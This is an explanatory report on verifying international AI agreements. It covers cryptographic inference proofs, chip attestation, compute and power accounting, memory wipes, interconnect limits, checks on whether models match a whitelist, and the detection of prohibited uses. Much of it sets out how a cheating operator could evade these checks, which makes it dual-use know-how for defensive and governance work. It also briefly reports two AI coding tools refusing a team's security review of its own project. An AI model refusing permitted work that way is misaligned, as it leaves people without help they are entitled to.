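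Sable's commitment works for any number of proofs, but each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs and therefore recommends the system only for open models.

Checking only a sample of the computation behind each answer adds even less overhead. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to the intermediate values, then reveals those along one path through the network, together with the weights involved. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion weights. However, the verifier sees some of the weights, and a single check does not test the rest of the network.

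*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also checks only a sample of steps, but it hides the weights. Its proof allows for normal rounding in each sampled step, so the operator can run the ordinary model instead of an integer version. Under the default settings, an operator can skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time.

Tightening the settings is expensive because the operator derives the random sample itself, from a hash of its own record, and can retry until it gets a lucky one. If half of the steps are bad, 105 random checks all miss them with probability 2^−105. Song allows for 2^64 retries, which leaves a chance of

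2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41.

Lowering the tolerated share from half to a tenth raises the number of checks in each of the proof's three groups from 105 to 691, and the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. A verifier who picks the sample after the record is fixed, as in Cankaya's audits, needs far fewer checks.

### What a proof leaves open

An operator could commit to an unapproved model and correctly prove every answer the model gives, so somebody has to check that the commitment matches a model on the whitelist. With Sable, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights of an open model. For a closed model, the evaluators could ask for proofs of the answers they receive during testing. They would then know that their results apply to the committed weights, and could put that commitment on the whitelist.

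Proofs also differ in what they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely next one after the given text. A stored reply can be checked token by token, but only against a looser criterion, and a reply that the operator cut short still passes. Sable's proof covers every generated token, the random draws and where the answer stops. Neither the weights nor a commitment to them shows what scaffold surrounds the model, so Song also commits the operator to its hidden prompts and sampling rule.

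According to Constantin, Anthropic expects that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. Proofs alone can't establish this because, as Song notes for FlashProve-Next, a proof shows that the operator has a valid record of the computation, not which chip produced it. An operator could prove every answer it reports and run another model on another chip. A regulator would first need a complete record of what left the chips, for example from network taps, and could then demand proofs for a random sample of it.

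The verifier has to trust the software that checks the proofs, but not the operator's hardware or the software that writes them, because a faulty proof should fail the check. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so people still have to compare them. The operator also has a reason to inspect the proof-writing software, since a mistake there could leak the weights.

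### Certificates signed by the chip

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that protects a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including the owner's own software. It can also produce a signed report of what it loaded, in a process called attestation:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
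2. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a running value: new value = hash(old value + hash of the next piece). Software can extend this value but can't reset it, so the final value depends on every piece and their order.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, which stops the operator from reusing an old report.
4. The chip signs the final value together with the random number.
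5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the value with the one it expects from approved software.

Weights are data, so this process doesn't necessarily cover them. To cover them, the approved program can hash the weights as it loads them and either add the hash to the report or refuse any model that isn't on the whitelist. Alternatively, whoever holds the key to encrypted weights can release it only to a machine with a valid report.

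Nvidia's data-center GPUs have supported attestation since the H100. The GPU produces a report on its own firmware and settings. The program that serves the model starts on the computer's main processor, so that processor needs a protected environment and its own report. The verifier has to check both reports and confirm that they belong to the same machine. Song points out that this approach does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

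Certificates add little computation compared with proofs, because the chips run the ordinary model at close to normal speed. They can also help with the inference claim if the approved program contains no code for training. A certificate doesn't cover what the program writes or where the text goes, so it can't support the use claim. It also covers only the machine that signed it. If the approved program has a flaw, the operator may be able to take control of it after the certificate is issued, and the signature will still be valid.

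### When the operator holds the machine

Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have described a system called Confidential Inference, in which users' data is readable only inside servers that can prove they are trustworthy. The system is also meant to help protect the model's weights from theft. The company running the model wants these protections to work, whereas a verifier has to assume that the operator it is checking wants to defeat them. The operator may also have the server in its own building for years.

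Manufacturers did not design these chips for that situation. Nvidia's declared threat model for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Since 2025, researchers have published attacks that let someone with physical access to a server read protected data on some processors, and even recover the key that signs the reports. With that key, an operator could sign a report for approved software while running something else, and the verifier would see a valid signature.

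A certificate is therefore good evidence when the operator controls the software but can't touch the hardware, as when a company rents servers from a cloud provider. If the operator owns the machines, the certificate is only as good as the seals, cameras or guards that keep the owner from opening them. Rival governments would also object that the signing keys come from a manufacturer in one of their countries or an ally's.

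| Route | Access needed | Cost | Trust needed | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | Ordinary queries and a trusted copy of the model | From cents for one-word queries to the cost of running the copy | The copy, and equal treatment of test queries and other traffic | The tested answers are statistically consistent with the claimed model |
| Cryptographic proofs | The approved commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof | About 41–94 times normal computing for each fully proved answer | The cryptography, the checking software, and the link between the commitment and the approved model | The committed weights give this answer to this prompt |
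| Hardware certificates | Signed reports and a list of approved software | Little extra computing, but only on chips that support it | The manufacturer, the chip's firmware, and whoever guards the machine | The machine loaded this software and, if the software checks them, these weights |

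## Ruling out work that was never declared

A replay, a proof or a certificate can confirm that a declared job ran as the operator described, but not that the operator ran nothing else. In arms control, this is the problem of completeness. An operator could pass every check on a million declared requests and still train a model between requests or in another building. A verifier can support the claim that a cluster does only inference only by showing that the cluster had no capacity left for other work.

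The signature check can detect some undeclared work because it raises an alarm when a chip does something unfamiliar, but it depends on a clean reference. The methods below instead try to limit how much undeclared work could fit on the chips.

### Counting what the chips could have done

The most direct method is resource accounting, which compares the work that the verifier has confirmed with the work the chips could have done. Take an invented cluster of 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Each can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so in a day the cluster can perform

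1,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 2.7 × 10^22 operations.

Suppose the recorded traffic shows how many tokens the cluster processed, and replayed samples confirm that the declared model produced them. That work accounts for 1.6 × 10^22 operations a day, or 60% of the cluster's capacity. If the operator used the other 40%, about 1.1 × 10^22 operations a day, entirely for training, the hidden run would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in 93 days. It would take longer in practice, because chips run well below their maximum speed during training.

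The gap doesn't prove cheating, since customers may have sent fewer requests at night and decode leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time. To shrink the gap, the verifier has to work out how long the declared jobs should have kept each part of the chip busy. Cankaya proposes simulating the operator's hardware, including its memory and memory speed, and comparing the simulation with the actual output tokens. An operator might exaggerate how slowly its declared work ran, for example by declaring smaller batches than it used. Exact replay can often expose this because batch size affects rounding. Cankaya only sketches the method and mentions then-unpublished work by others.

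The number format matters too. An A100 performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit integers as on 16-bit numbers. If declared 16-bit work uses a share h of capacity, and hidden work runs γ times as fast, then

hidden work ≤ (1 − h) × γ.

For the invented cluster, this gives 40% of its 16-bit capacity if the hidden work also uses 16-bit numbers, and 80% if it uses 8-bit integers.

### What a power meter adds

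Every operation uses energy, so a power meter ought to reduce these figures. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated by how much. They assume that the verifier trusts the meter and has confirmed that the declared work really ran. The verifier knows only roughly what that work should cost in energy, and hidden work can use up the difference between a cheap honest run and an expensive one:

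hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in the overhead) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation.

The overhead is the energy that the chip uses for anything other than computing. On an A100, a 16-bit operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the values the chip multiplied. A hidden 8-bit operation could cost as little as 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts. The worst case occurs when declared work fills 42% of capacity:

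0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16,

where 0.26 is the contribution of the overhead. The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in 16-bit arithmetic over the whole period.

This calculation sets every uncertain quantity to the value that most favors the cheater, but those values may not be able to occur together in a single run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also built pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 41% of capacity. The true worst case for this chip lies between 41% and 116%.

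The bound tightens as the verifier learns more:

| What the verifier knows besides the meter reading | Largest hidden work, as a share of 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The same, and that hidden work uses 16-bit numbers | 66% |
| The energy cost of declared work, from re-running it, but not the chip's clock speed | About 100% |
| The energy cost from re-running, and the clock speed | 34% |
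| The same, and that hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two measured parts of a language model | 7.1% |
| The same, and that the chip was never cold and idle | 5.9% |

Re-running the declared work helps a great deal, but only if the verifier also knows the clock speed of the operator's chip, because the energy per operation changes with the voltage, which rises and falls with clock speed. Nobody has a deployable way to observe that speed, though Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick it up. The 34% bound also depends on the assumption that the verifier's chips and the operator's differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. Four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, which supports the assumption for chips of the same model. A gap of 0.2 picojoules, which might occur between different makes of chip, would raise the bound to about 54%.

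The fall from 34% to 7.1% comes from assuming that the cheater's hidden work is useful. The 0.51-picojoule figure is for multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing. When Kimpson and colleagues ran an 8-bit version of a real language-model layer on real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. That is a more realistic figure for useful hidden work, but they measured only two configurations, and a cheater might find one that uses less energy.

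For the invented cluster, the meter alone does not lower the limits on hidden work. With 60% of capacity declared, the energy budget would allow more hidden work than the chips have time to do, so the limits stay at 40% for 16-bit work and 80% for 8-bit work. If the verifier can re-run the declared work and observe the clock, the same formulas give limits of about 21% and 32%. This calculation assumes every chip is equally busy and identical to the one tested. Kimpson and colleagues offer no bound for a whole building, where the operator can choose how to spread its declared work over the chips.

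### Filling the memory

Hidden work also needs memory for its weights. A memory challenge fills the spare memory with random data, so a hidden model would displace some of that data and delay the machine's answers. Monfared and colleagues ran such a test on a single H100.

Timing is harder in a large cluster because the operator could keep the data on a neighboring server. Cankaya estimates that a server takes 70–200 nanoseconds to read its own memory and 1,000–2,000 to fetch data from another server. A good probe should detect that difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration over a network.

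A memory wipe goes further and overwrites everything, so that a hidden training run loses its weights. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports early tests by the engineering firm Amodo Design:

1. The verifier sends a short random seed.
2. The machine computes a long series of numbers from it, each of which depends on earlier ones, and fills its memory with them.
3. The verifier asks for the numbers at random locations and sets a deadline too short for the machine to recompute them.

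The deadline in the test design is one millisecond. The processor measured in the tests can compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, while recomputing a missing number takes at least 65,536, so a machine that answers on time must have stored the number. Filling the memory is slow because the machine has to compute many more numbers than it keeps. Filling 130 gibibytes in one piece would have taken about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into sections and filling them in parallel is much faster. Scaling up from measurements on other hardware, samdorey estimates that this would take 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system. Disks are far slower to fill. A one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, and a GB200 system with 15 terabytes could take more than 24 hours.

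The operator has to wipe everything at the same time, since it could otherwise move the hidden weights from one device to the next. A little memory always stays unwiped because the machine needs it to run the wipe. samdorey expects this to be less than one gibibyte. If that is per machine, 1,000 machines together could retain about a terabyte, enough for a very large model.

Wipes limit how long hidden work can accumulate. If the invented cluster wiped everything once a week, a hidden 16-bit run could use at most seven days of spare capacity, or about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, before it had to start again. This limit holds only if network taps or similar controls stop the operator from sending the weights out before the wipe and bringing them back. Wiping the chips' memory weekly would take about 0.4% of the cluster's time at the estimated speed. Wiping the disks too would take at least 14%,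 so the operator would want to keep its disks elsewhere, behind a monitored link.

### Slowing the links between groups of chips

Interconnect limits, the slow links between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart suggested, are meant to make large hidden training runs impractical. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, explain the reasoning with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. In ordinary training, each group works on its own copy of the model and exchanges gradients at every step. At two bytes per gradient, that is 1.34 terabytes in each direction. If a step takes ten seconds, the link must carry

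2 × 1.34 × 10^12 ÷ 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes a second.

For inference, the link carries only text. If a group has 72 chips, each chip handles 10,000 tokens a second and each token takes two bytes, the total is

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes a second.

Training thus needs more than 100,000 times as much bandwidth, and a limit anywhere between the two figures would barely affect inference.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two machines with two A100s each. Training sent 2–3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of one megabyte a second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so honest operators would need an exception for it. The limit also has to increase with the size of the group, since one megabyte a second would be too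 little for the 72 busy chips in their example.

Low-communication training is the main threat to this method. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo with an exchange only every 500 steps, which cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still caught it, because each exchange produced a burst of 150–200 megabytes a second. But they did not compress the data. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes 150-fold compression with little loss, based on a published training run of a 72-billion-weight model. Exchanging data every 500 steps and compressing it 150-fold would together reduce the traffic by a factor of

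500 × 150 = 75,000,

which is most of the gap that the method relies on. An operator could also spread each exchange over time to avoid bursts. Ansari cites researchers who already consider networking restrictions "increasingly questionable" for this reason.

The model also learns less from each operation when its copies exchange data rarely. Rahman's simulations include this loss. Assuming that each site has the computing power of at most 16 H100s, Rahman estimates that the hardware to complete a run of 10^25 operations within about two years would cost $12.9 million if the sites have connections of one gigabit a second, $30.7 million at 100 megabits, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.79 billion at 10 megabits. The last speed is 1.25 megabytes a second, close to the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose. A strict limit might therefore deter evasion, though it can't make it impossible.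 However, Rahman extrapolates from much smaller experiments, and the groups in a monitored data center could be much larger than 16 chips, which would probably make evasion cheaper.

A larger group can also train a model without using the slow links. A group of 128 H100s running at 40% of its maximum speed would reach 10^24 operations in about 230 days. Reinforcement learning and LoRA need less communication than ordinary training, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both for later work. They also want to repeat the tests on modern hardware, look for the most demanding honest inference and the least demanding dangerous training, and have people try to defeat the limit. Their version of the limit is software on the operator's machines, and the operator could easily falsify it.

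### Sites that nobody declared

All these methods need access to the machines. A reader of Cankaya's proposal, posted online as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, objected that it fails if a government can build data centers the verifier doesn't know about, and was told that this was true but out of scope. The usual answer is to track chips from the factory onwards. In Rahman's simulations, an evader could pass 10^24 operations within two years using two sites with 16 H100s each, at a total cost of $1.6 million. Neither site is large enough for the draft treaty to require registration.

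*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether US electricity companies could find such sites. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. Few businesses have such a constant load, so a site with its own meter would stand out. Utilities have already found loads of this size. British Columbia's electricity company compared readings from different levels of the grid to locate cannabis growers who were stealing power, and reduced the thefts by over 80%.

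An operator could hide the chips' power use within that of a larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to conceal 16 chips. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 of these sites for two years. If inspectors visit a random share s of the candidate sites, they miss all 130 with probability (1 − s)^130. They can reduce this probability to 5% by visiting 2.3% of the candidates over the two years, or fewer than 3,000 sites a year. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

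Smaller runs are much harder to find because they use fewer sites. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 13 sites, and finding it would take some 24,000 inspections a year. For Rahman's two-site run, the same formula gives about 91,000 inspections a year, so this method can't enforce the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations. Parshall also assumes that inspectors always recognize the chips, that the meter data are genuine and that the operator doesn't generate its own power. A domestic regulator might be able to rely on the meter data, but a rival government could falsify them.

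### How much hidden work would matter

The table applies the methods to the invented cluster, assuming that hidden training uses 16-bit numbers and runs at full speed. Kimpson and colleagues think a frontier model is much more likely to be trained with 16-bit numbers than with 8-bit integers.

| Method, in addition to accounting for 60% of capacity | Hidden training still possible | Shortest time to 10^24 operations |
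|---|---|---|
| None, or a power meter alone | 40% of capacity | 93 days |
| Power meter, re-running and a known clock speed | About 21% | 174 days |
| Slow links between groups of 128 chips, if they prevent joint training | About 5%, in any one group | About two years |
| Complete weekly memory wipes, if no weights escape | 7.5 × 10^22 operations per run | Never |

Whether these amounts matter depends on the size of the cluster and what the hidden work is for. A hidden share of 5% is nearly harmless for the 1,000 A100s, but in a data center with 200,000 H100s it would reach the same ceiling in little more than a day. Cankaya leaves open how many secret training runs, and of what size, would defeat an agreement to slow down AI.

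Prohibited uses can require far less computing than any of these methods could detect. Writing 10,000 posts of 60 tokens each with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token takes about 1.2 × 10^17 operations, or one part in 225,000 of the invented cluster's daily capacity. Even if the chips ran at 1% of their normal efficiency, the work would take less than 0.05% of the cluster's time that day. To find the posts, a verifier would have to intercept them as they left the cluster.

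## Deciding which models match the whitelist

An auditor who knows exactly which files an operator's chips loaded still has to decide whether those files, and the software around them, count as a model on the whitelist. Operators keep changing the models they serve, and much of what determines a system's behavior lies outside the weights, so this can require judgement. Cankaya calls checking a deployed system against an established whitelist "unambiguous and deterministic", and says judgement comes in only when the parties decide whether to add a new model. That is true if each entry on the list is the hash of a file.

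### One bit makes a new model

If the whitelist is a list of hashes, a program hashes the model's weights and checks whether the result is on the list. The parties have to agree on the order in which the program reads the weights, since saving the same weights in another file format would otherwise change the hash. Once they agree on this, they can't dispute whether a model matches. But flipping one bit among a trillion weights would stop the hash from matching, even though it would rarely have a noticeable effect on the model.

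Quantization changes nearly every number in the file, so whether the result is still the same model depends on the definition. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) treats 8-bit and 4-bit versions as the same model as the 16-bit original, and tests for the change in precision separately. The test uses summaries that the provider releases, and it usually detected the change. With a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, though, it caught the 8-bit version only 4–45% of the time, depending on the subject, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

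LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

new weights = W + B × A.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 16 columns and A 16 rows. The adapter then has 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W. An adapter this small can still have a large effect. Ansari warns that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards a developer trained into a model.

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) catalogues 48 ways of adapting a trained model. Knowledge editing and activation steering can both change a model's behavior substantially with almost no computing. Knowledge editing rewrites selected weights to change what the model outputs as fact, which also changes the hash. Activation steering adds numbers to the model's internal values while it runs, so the weights and their hash stay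 the same.

Speculative decoding adds a whole second model without necessarily changing the answers. If the small model gives a token probability q and the large one gives it p, the software accepts the small model's choice with probability

min(1, p ÷ q),

and otherwise draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model had made too unlikely. Suppose the small model chooses "closed" 60% of the time and "shut" 40%, while the large model would choose each half the time. The software accepts "shut" always and "closed" five times in six, so "closed" comes out 50% of the time. The rejected 10% becomes "shut", which also reaches 50%. The small model affects only the speed, unless the operator uses a looser rule. Ansari considered draft-model accounting as a way of governing inference but dropped it, having found at most one academic source and no vendor that offered it.

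| Change | Does the hash of the approved weights change? | Can behavior change? | Would a verifier notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Yes | Yes, usually slightly | Yes from the hash, usually from outputs |
| Separate LoRA adapter | No | Yes | Only by hashing everything loaded, or by replay |
| Merged or patched weights | Yes | Yes | Yes from the hash, but answers may not reveal a narrow patch |
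| Activation steering | No | Yes | By replay, if the effect is large enough |
| Small model for faster decoding | No | Not under the exact rule | Only if the operator declares it or the check covers all loaded files |
| System prompt, tools or memory | No | Yes | In recorded prompts |

The parties could keep using exact hashes without approving every converted copy by hand. The operator would declare the conversion program and its settings, and the verifier would run the same conversion on the approved weights and compare hashes. The same check works for merging an approved adapter if both sides round the same way. It establishes where a file came from, but the parties have to decide whether the converted model is still acceptable when they choose which conversions to allow.

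### Kimi K2 under one name

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 model, and many other companies sell access to it. Customers noticed large differences in tool calls, the structured requests through which a model asks the surrounding software to run a search, for example. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each service and compares the results with those of Moonshot's own. It measures how many tool calls have a valid structure, and how far the two services agree on when to call a tool:

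similarity = 2 × requests on which both call a tool ÷ (the vendor's calls + Moonshot's calls).

Because the model draws tokens at random, Moonshot's service agrees with itself only about 84% of the time on this measure. The lowest score in repeated runs was 82.71%, and Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. These are some of the results for the 0905 version of the model in November 2025:

| Service or software | Tool calls attempted | Calls with valid structure | Similarity |
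|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | About 84%, with itself |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

Twelve of the 14 services and programs from outside Moonshot passed on similarity, but six of them got the structure wrong in about a quarter of their calls. Groq got every structure right but failed on similarity. Nebius's score implies that it called a tool on only about 485 of the 1,274 requests where Moonshot's service did.

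These figures don't show that anyone ran different weights. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported to wrong sampling settings. An engineer's account in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much else can go wrong. Running the published weights on vLLM at first produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. There were three causes:

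- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often just continued the conversation.
- It turned empty messages into a data structure, which then appeared as stray text in the prompt.
- It discarded tool calls whose labels had a slightly unusual format.

Moonshot fixed the first two problems by changing the template that arranges a conversation into a prompt, without changing the weights. The number of valid calls rose to 1,007, but the model still sometimes called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks the tokens for any tool not offered. vLLM had no equivalent.

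A whitelist of weight hashes would have accepted both the broken version and the repaired one. For a customer, the two were hardly the same product. A safety evaluator who tested the broken version would have greatly underestimated how capable the model was as an agent.

### Three rules for sameness

The parties could require identical files, outputs within a tolerance, or equal results on agreed evaluations.

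| Rule | What it lets through | What it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Identical files | New prompts and tools, activation steering, faulty serving software | Harmless conversions and repairs to the weights |
| Outputs within a tolerance | Small or rare changes, including behavior that appears only on unusual prompts | Honest operators whose hardware or software rounds differently |
| Equal evaluation results | Any model with similar scores, even an unrelated one | Honest operators with faulty settings or an unlucky test run |

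Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler way to set the tolerance than collecting honest runs on several types of chip. The verifier deliberately runs the approved model with a small degradation, such as storing the results for earlier tokens in 8 bits, and accepts anything that differs from the approved model no more than this degraded version does. The tolerance can then be calculated, but someone still has to choose how much degradation to allow. In their experiments with a tolerance wide enough for different chips, the standard score for one model could not reliably detect a simulated bug that made the software pick at random between the two likeliest tokens 1% of the time. Other ways of combining the scores did better.

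Small permitted changes can also add up. Even if version 2 is close enough to version 1, and version 3 is close enough to version 2, version 3 may be too far from version 1. If the verifier compares each version only with the last one that passed, an operator that updates its model every month could change it a lot in a year without failing a check. The verifier should therefore always compare against the version that the evaluators approved.

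Evaluation scores are the loosest evidence of identity. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and a test has 500 questions. Chance alone will often separate their scores by up to

2 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.05,

or five percentage points, so any rule that tolerates honest bad luck also accepts a model that is slightly worse or better. Matching scores do not show that two models behave alike outside the test, and an operator can train a substitute to do well on it. Longer and more varied tests help. Moonshot includes a mathematics test with very long answers because short ones hide some errors caused by quantization. Its full set of six tests took about 15 hours on 16 chips.

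For rival governments, requiring identical files looks like the best rule, provided that the whitelist entry covers more than the weights. Cankaya's proposed rules already require developers to commit to scaffolds and everything else they use for inference. An entry could include the prompt template, the sampling settings, the serving software and any draft model, along with a list of permitted conversions. Replay would then test whether the operator ran that combination. Cankaya's claim holds for such a list, but only because the parties made many of the difficult judgements when they wrote the entries.

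### How EU law defines a new model

Existing law is a poor guide to whether two models are the same, because it defines a new model to settle which company owes documentation and risk assessments. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that distillation, quantization and merging make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

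For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations, 100 times the further training that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. A LoRA run that removes a model's safeguards could use a tiny fraction of either amount. Afdideh and colleagues cite legal scholars who raise the same objection, arguing that a threshold based on computation may miss edits that use little computation but have large effects. The European Commission set the threshold high on purpose, and its *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning should stay below it. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 that enforcement can include fines.

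If the Commission's definition were used as a whitelist rule, a developer could retrain an approved model for years under the same entry. EU regulation addresses this by requiring repeated assessment. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, a developer of a model with systemic risk carries out a full risk assessment before release. It also runs lighter tests at trigger points, which may depend on elapsed time, training computation, computation at inference, or new users and abilities to act. Each company sets and justifies these points in its own safety framework. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the full process also applies before a significant update, but two companies can interpret "significant" differently and a program can't apply the term.

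### Getting onto the list

Under the EU code, developers assess their own models, with independent evaluators as a check. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer may skip the outside evaluation if it can't find qualified evaluators, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The test for similarity includes comparable benchmark results, so the code uses a version of the equal-results rule. That rule is easier to defend as a way to spare a company duplicate work than as a way to establish which model a rival is running.

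Rival governments probably wouldn't accept each other's test results or hand over their weights. They could run an agreed set of evaluations inside the sealed auditing environment, as part of the standard suite that Cankaya suggests. The developer should commit to the weights before the evaluators reveal the questions, because otherwise it could train the model on those questions.

The evaluators also need to test the version the operator will deploy, with the same number format, tools and computing budget. The EU code applies to models and not to the systems built on them, but it still calls for developers to consider the surrounding software and the computation available at inference. Ansari goes further and argues that an agent's abilities can come from its scaffold as much as from its model.

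Approving every scaffold separately would soon become unmanageable. If 1,000 companies built agents on one approved model and each updated its agent weekly, there would be 52,000 versions a year. Testing each version as much as Moonshot's six benchmarks require, which check only that a model runs correctly, would occupy about 1,400 chips all year. Approval is harder still for agents with memory, because their saved notes differ for every user and change every day, so nobody can hash them in advance.

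A more practical approach is to approve a model together with limits such as which tools it may use, how long it may keep notes, and how many tokens it may spend on a task. Evaluators would test it in the strongest scaffold they can build within those limits, and any weaker agent could then run without separate approval. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets makers of medical software describe planned changes in advance. Afdideh and colleagues report that audits of these submissions found missing technical details. Such omissions would be a serious flaw in an agreement between rivals.

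A program could check some of these limits, because system prompts, tool descriptions and retrieved notes reach the model as tokens and so appear in the recorded traffic. But a single tool that runs code can do almost anything, and an operator could split one long task among many sessions that each stay within the limits. The verifier would need to connect those sessions, and somebody would have to judge whether they amounted to one agent.

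Approval should also expire, because engineers build better scaffolds and evaluators write better tests, so a model that passed in March might fail in September even if its file hasn't changed. The EU code requires companies to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. A whitelist could work the same way, with a fixed expiry date that any program can check and an earlier review if someone finds a dangerous new way to use the model. The parties would need to agree beforehand on who can demand that review and whether the model may keep running during it, since suspending a widely used model would cut off every service built on it.

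## Judging whether outputs serve a prohibited use

An operator that runs only approved models can still use them for prohibited purposes. Replaying a sampled answer can confirm which model produced it but not its purpose, which often depends on facts outside the text. Cankaya therefore expects checks for prohibited use to need judgement calls, even if programs do most of the screening.

### The same text for different purposes

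A sampled output might be a 60-word message urging people to vote against a bridge toll. A residents' association might publish it under its own name, or a foreign intelligence agency might post it under 5,000 invented names. Cankaya's example list of prohibited uses includes covert influence campaigns, but the deception happens after the message leaves the data center, so the text alone doesn't show whether the use is prohibited. A rule against all political campaigning is easier to apply, but it also forbids the residents' association's message. Anthropic prohibited all political campaigning with Claude in 2024, and according to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), most of the election-related activity the company removed was general campaigning.

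A list of weaknesses in a company's login page helps the company's own testers fix them, but it also helps a thief break in. The difference is whether the company gave permission, and the person asking can simply claim that it did. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, discuss a question from a public forum whose author wanted to imitate password guessing from many addresses, supposedly to test their own website. Three security experts classified it as high-risk anyway. AI tools can also refuse legitimate requests. The newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a team that asked two AI coding tools for a security review of its own open-source project. Both refused, and the team turned to open-weight models.

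A vaccine laboratory and a weapons program practicing with harmless material can use exactly the same protocol for growing bacteria and purifying a protein from them. For chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, Cankaya's list forbids helping users who have not been approved, so the verifier would check who the user is instead of guessing what they intend. That works if a university can prove its identity to somebody the verifier trusts. It helps much less if the operator is a government that can issue whatever credentials it likes.

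### Projects made of harmless requests

Every request in a prohibited project may be harmless by itself. In an influence campaign, one account might ask for a summary of local complaints and another for twenty short posts about a bridge. Anthropic used Clio, a system that looks for patterns across conversations, to find many accounts that were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service and removed them.

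Clio works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy.
4. Analysts look through the groups. In safety investigations, a few authorized staff can read the conversations behind a suspicious one.

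In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. The test did not measure whether Clio could recognize purposes. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot determine a user's true intent, will not find an isolated case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's results alone.

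A random sample of single requests would almost certainly miss such a project. If the project makes 200 of the 17 billion requests that a large data center answers in a day, a sample of 10,000 has about one chance in 8,500 of including any of them. An auditor needs at least two to notice a connection. The verifier could instead pick customers at random and examine all their requests. This is a reasonable check on customers, but a cheating operator also controls the customer records.

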